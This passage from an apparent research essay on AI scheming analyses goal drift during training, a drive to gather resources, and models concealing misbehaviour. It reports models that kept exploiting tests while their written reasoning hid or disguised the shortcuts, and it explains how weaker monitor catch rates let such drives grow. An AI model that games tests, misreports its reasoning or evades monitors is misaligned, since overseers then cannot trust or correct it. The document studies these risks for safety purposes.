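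Carlsmith credits a third doubt to Katja Grace. If almost any long-term goal would lead a model to play along with training, the particular goal makes no difference to its reward, so nothing stops training from replacing one such goal with another, such as wanting paperclips with wanting staples. A model that wanted paperclips and foresaw this would have less reason to play along, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't play along.

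This drift is less reassuring for an acquisitive drive than for a particular goal, because money, computing power and access are useful for making both paperclips and staples. Training could replace the model's final goal repeatedly and leave it just as inclined to gather resources, provided each new goal still gave it a reason to play along with training. The drive would show in the model's behavior again, where training can penalize it, only if Carlsmith is right in his guess that a model expecting to drift wouldn't play along.

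The looser version is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith notes that a model may accept some change to its goals because refusing to cooperate would change them more. An altruist already trapped in the desert might stack bricks as well as possible because a failed escape would lead to worse changes. But if the changes are large enough, developers still get what they wanted, because a model that starts out scheming and ends up caring only about its assigned tasks is no longer a danger when training finishes.

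### The period before a model can hide

Concealment requires a model to know that it is in training and to expect that holding back will protect it. Carlsmith lists this knowledge, called situational awareness, as a prerequisite for scheming. A drive that forms earlier will therefore be expressed openly and penalized for a time. Penalties work faster while overreach is still fairly common, so even a short period of this could remove most of the drive. Concealment after that would preserve only what was left. If overreach had already fallen from 20% of cases to 1%, it would not return to 20% just because the penalties had stopped.

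This is a good reply to the worry that a fully formed drive will go into hiding on the first day of safety training, but it assumes that the drive is penalized before the model understands its situation. Pretraining text describes how companies train and test AI, so a model may have some situational awareness before its first penalty. The drive may also form late, for example through long reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in a model that already knows a great deal about its situation. The reply also assumes that training discourages the drive on balance while the model still expresses it openly. If extra access brings more reward than the penalties remove, training during that period strengthens the drive.

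So the reply is strongest when the drive comes from pretraining, the model doesn't yet recognize when it is being trained, and safety training starts before much capability training. It offers little reassurance about a drive that task reward builds up later.

### Hidden reasoning about visible shortcuts

In October 2026 Google reported a case that people could easily mistake for a drive going into hiding. The company analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a comparable run where the grader could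 not see the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. If that figure tracks the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80, a drop of about 10%, which is much less than 61%. The two measures count different things, and the model may still have mentioned most of its shortcuts but in fewer words.

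The model stopped discussing the shortcuts openly but kept taking them during training, and researchers could find them by reading its solutions. If the drive itself were concealed, shortcuts would become rare in training and reappear where the model expected no penalty. The model also need not have intended to conceal anything. If a shortcut with an open explanation earned less reward than a silent one, training would shift the model towards the silent one, just as penalizing requests for administrator rights can shift an agent towards other broad permissions.

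Reasoning can also stop matching behaviour when nobody penalizes its content. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems with exploitable tests. The prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most settings. Some runs included a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its original output probabilities. With a larger KL penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often used an exploit while its reasoning described an honest attempt. One plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so keeping it incurred no penalty. Wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague, rose in some of these runs but not consistently.

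Hidden expression still matters for the exposure argument because it makes a grader less likely to notice the drive. If a grader relies on written reasoning and its catch rate falls from 50% to 10%, the penalty must be five times larger to offset the same reward. A drive that training had been weakening could then start to grow without any change in the model's aims.

Developers may be able to avoid teaching a model to hide its bad behaviour. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect, which suggests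 that the detected and undetected hacks had a common source. But the method requires a monitor to detect some bad behaviour, and it would detect none if a model concealed its drive well enough throughout training.
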